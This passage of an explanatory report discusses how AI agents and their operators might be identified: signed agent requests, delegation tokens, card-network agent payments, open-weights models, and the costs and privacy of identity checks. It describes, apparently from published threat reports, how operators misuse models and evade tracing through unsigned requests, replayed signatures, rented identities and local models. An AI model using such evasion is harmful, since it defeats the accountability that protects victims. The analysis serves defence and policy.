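The threshold also leaves out small users. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts it at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 of them. Linked data centres count together, and the threshold seems to cover all the affected customers combined, so a large host may still have to ask small customers about their owners. But the servers in the threat reports mostly ran ordinary software that sent requests to someone else's model, and a host that rents out machines without advanced chips isn't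 covered at all.

Hosts that already serve such companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, and the department is taking comments until 19 January.

### How an agent proves whose it is

When an AI system causes harm, an investigator may not know whom to investigate. This problem also appears in the threat reports. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Chan, Kolt and colleagues, proposes addressing it by giving each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session, an identifier with information attached for anyone who deals with that instance.

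Engineers at Cloudflare and Google are working on a simpler tool that identifies the agent's provider. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how an agent can sign its requests to websites:

1. The agent's provider creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address, normally a fixed location on its own domain.
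2. When the agent wants a page, it uses the private key to sign the name of the website and the address where the public key is. The signature also covers its own start and expiry times.
3. The agent sends the request, the signature and the address together.
4. The website fetches the public key from the address, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and checks the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the website can log, limit or block the agent by its address, as it might now do with an IP address.

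As an example with small numbers, suppose the provider publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. The agent converts the text it is signing into the number 5, raises it to the power 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. Since 5⁷ = 78,125, the remainder is 14, which is the signature. The website raises 14 to the power 3 to get 2,744, divides that by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the number it calculates from the request. If someone had changed the text so that it gave 6, the numbers would not match. Real keys are far too large for anyone to work out the secret number from the published ones.

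A valid signature shows only that somebody with the private key signed the request. Meunier and Major acknowledge that it doesn't show who runs the agent or whether the agent is harmless. An operator can also abandon one address and set up another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this because they designed the method for honest agents.

Attackers can also reuse an honest agent's signature. In its basic form, the signature covers the website's name but not the page or the content of the message, so anyone who sees one request can use its signature on the same website until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, and the one in their example lasts about three. Agents can reduce the risk by signing more of the request.

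The method does make requests easier to trace through a proxy, which replaces the sender's IP address with its own but usually leaves the signature intact. A website that was attacked could send the signed request to the provider, which could search its logs for an agent that visited the site at that time.

Some companies already use the standard. According to *web-bot-auth*, a post on a personal blog, OpenAI signs the requests of its web-browsing agent Operator, and Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the web host Vercel can verify signatures. The post gives 30 April 2026 as the deadline for submitting the standard for approval, but Meunier and Major's text was still a working draft on 1 September.

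#### Would signatures have helped?

Signing works best when the model provider also runs the browser, but many of the agents in the threat reports worked differently. GTG-20006 ran its workflows with Claude Code, which normally runs on the user's own computer. When such an agent registers a domain, the registrar receives a connection from the operator's machine, so Anthropic cannot sign it. The operator could sign it but has no reason to.

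Websites could still benefit if most honest agents signed. Suppose a site gets 1,000 automated visits a day, of which 100 are hostile. If a fifth of the honest agents sign, 720 honest visits remain unsigned and about 12% of the unsigned visits are hostile. If four-fifths sign, 180 honest visits remain unsigned and the hostile share rises to about 36%. The site would then have more reason to look closely at unsigned visits, though an agent that controls an ordinary browser can try to pass as a person.

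The table applies both kinds of identification to five published cases.

| Case | Identity checks by the model provider | Signed agent requests |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen keys (GTG-50029) | Would have named the keys' owners | Little use, since the operator ran the attack tools and could leave requests unsigned |
| Bangladeshi pool of 29 accounts (GTG-54006) | Could have made the pool much harder to build | No use, since Claude was writing text |
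| Dating apps (GTG-15001) | Might have caught accounts that staff held directly; otherwise would have named resellers | No use, since the messages went through the studio's own apps |
| Bots opening accounts on exchanges (GTG-50020) | The actor could intercept a real person's check | Little use, since the bots posed as people |
| Life-sciences platform | Would have worked only if Anthropic's partners identified their users | No use, since the platform was asking for research help |

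### Delegation and agent payments

Meunier and Major leave out the person who sent the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South, Marro and colleagues, proposes identifying that person by extending the standards behind "log in with" buttons. The agent would carry three linked digital tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token records what the user has allowed the agent to do. A registrar selling a domain to an agent could then check whether a known person had authorised the purchase. But the tokens are only as reliable as the user's log-in, so someone using a rented identity could still authorise an agent.

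Card networks have a stronger reason to build such a system because they have to settle disputes over purchases. In April 2025, Mastercard announced Agent Pay, which registers agents and gives them tokens to use in place of card numbers. Visa followed in October with its Trusted Agent Protocol, which builds on the same kind of signed request and lets a shop check that Visa has approved the agent. In December, Visa said it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases by agents. In March 2026, Santander and Mastercard announced a live payment by an agent in Europe.

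These schemes could give investigators a link they usually lack, because an agent payment connects a cardholder, an agent and a purchase. If an operator's agent bought a server this way, the card network could tell investigators which agent to ask about.

However, the schemes identify agents that spend money, and most of the money in the published fraud cases came from people. Users of the dating apps bought coins themselves. An operator who needs a domain can type in a card number or pay in cryptocurrency. The published descriptions of the card networks' schemes and the signing method don't seem to include tests against operators trying to avoid identification.

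### Models that no provider runs

All of these checks need a company to carry them out. An operator who runs an open-weights model on their own machine has no provider to check their passport, sign their agent's requests or log their prompts.

The Chinese "cyber special operations" that targeted Takaichi already seem to work this way. OpenAI reports that they involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms, and used locally run models, especially Chinese ones.

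A Cambodian romance scam in the same OpenAI report shows the kind of evidence that would be lost if operators stopped using providers. The scammers advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a receptionist sent the men to Telegram, where staff pressed them to pay for a series of "tasks". OpenAI could read reports listing each victim and the amount the scammers hoped to take. It also saw messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. One user gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

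If the scammers had used an open-weights model for all this, OpenAI would have seen none of it. But the social media company would still have known who paid for the adverts. The links to Telegram contained tracking codes, the fake dating platforms needed hosting, and victims paid by bank transfer or digital wallet. An investigator could have traced the payments and infrastructure without knowing which model wrote the messages, though probably more slowly, and with much less evidence of what the scammers intended.

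Hosts may also have records of the model itself. Large open-weights models need expensive hardware, which many operators would rent. A compressed copy of DeepSeek-R1 fits on one server with eight H100 chips, about 1% of the threshold in the November rule. The host would know who paid for the server but normally couldn't see the prompts. Smaller models can run on a good laptop, which leaves no record with a host.

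*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) considered whether companies that supply computing power or online tools could require identification before serving agents that people run themselves. That seems the most practical approach, since an agent that registers domains needs a registrar whichever model it uses. Controlling the models is harder. The November rule formally removed a 2025 export control on model weights, and that control had never applied to published weights.

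### Cost, exclusion and anonymity

Checking everyone would be expensive, and many customers would leave before finishing. At an invented price of $2 a check, a provider with 100 million accounts would spend $200 million. Checking only suspicious accounts would be much cheaper. The test in the earlier example flagged 9,000 malicious accounts and about 100,000 innocent ones, and checking all of them would cost roughly $220,000.

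An identity check also harms wrongly flagged customers less than a ban does. Suppose 95% of the innocent customers pass, and a third of the malicious ones pass using rented or stolen identities. The provider would lose about 5,000 innocent customers instead of 100,000, and would still remove 6,000 malicious accounts. It can keep watching the 3,000 that passed, and the identities they used may provide leads.

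Some innocent people can't pass an identity check. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have a valid document from a country that the provider doesn't serve. Providers could accept other evidence, such as a letter from a university, but each type of evidence they accept is another thing operators can forge.

Small developers similarly worry that agent identification could let a few large companies decide which agents may use the web. Meunier and Major's method doesn't require anyone's permission, and publishing a key costs much less than buying dedicated IP addresses. But each website can choose which signatures to accept, and many leave that choice to a company such as Cloudflare. Card networks go further and approve agents themselves.

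The most difficult objection to identity checks is the loss of anonymity. Dissidents can look like operators, so if companies checked only suspicious accounts, they would most often ask for names from the people with the best reasons to hide them. Identity documents can also leak. In 2025, Discord said that hackers had accessed a supplier's systems and might have exposed about 70,000 users' ID photos. Leaked documents help other operators pass checks.

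A provider can reduce this risk by having a specialist firm verify the document and report only the result. *Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, proposes that a trusted issuer give each person one digital credential, which they could use to show a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. The website could limit each person to one account. This would make account pools much harder to build, although people could still sell or lend their credentials.

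The design would also prevent websites from linking a person's accounts on different services. That protects dissidents well, but two model providers investigating the same operator couldn't use the credential to match the operator's accounts.
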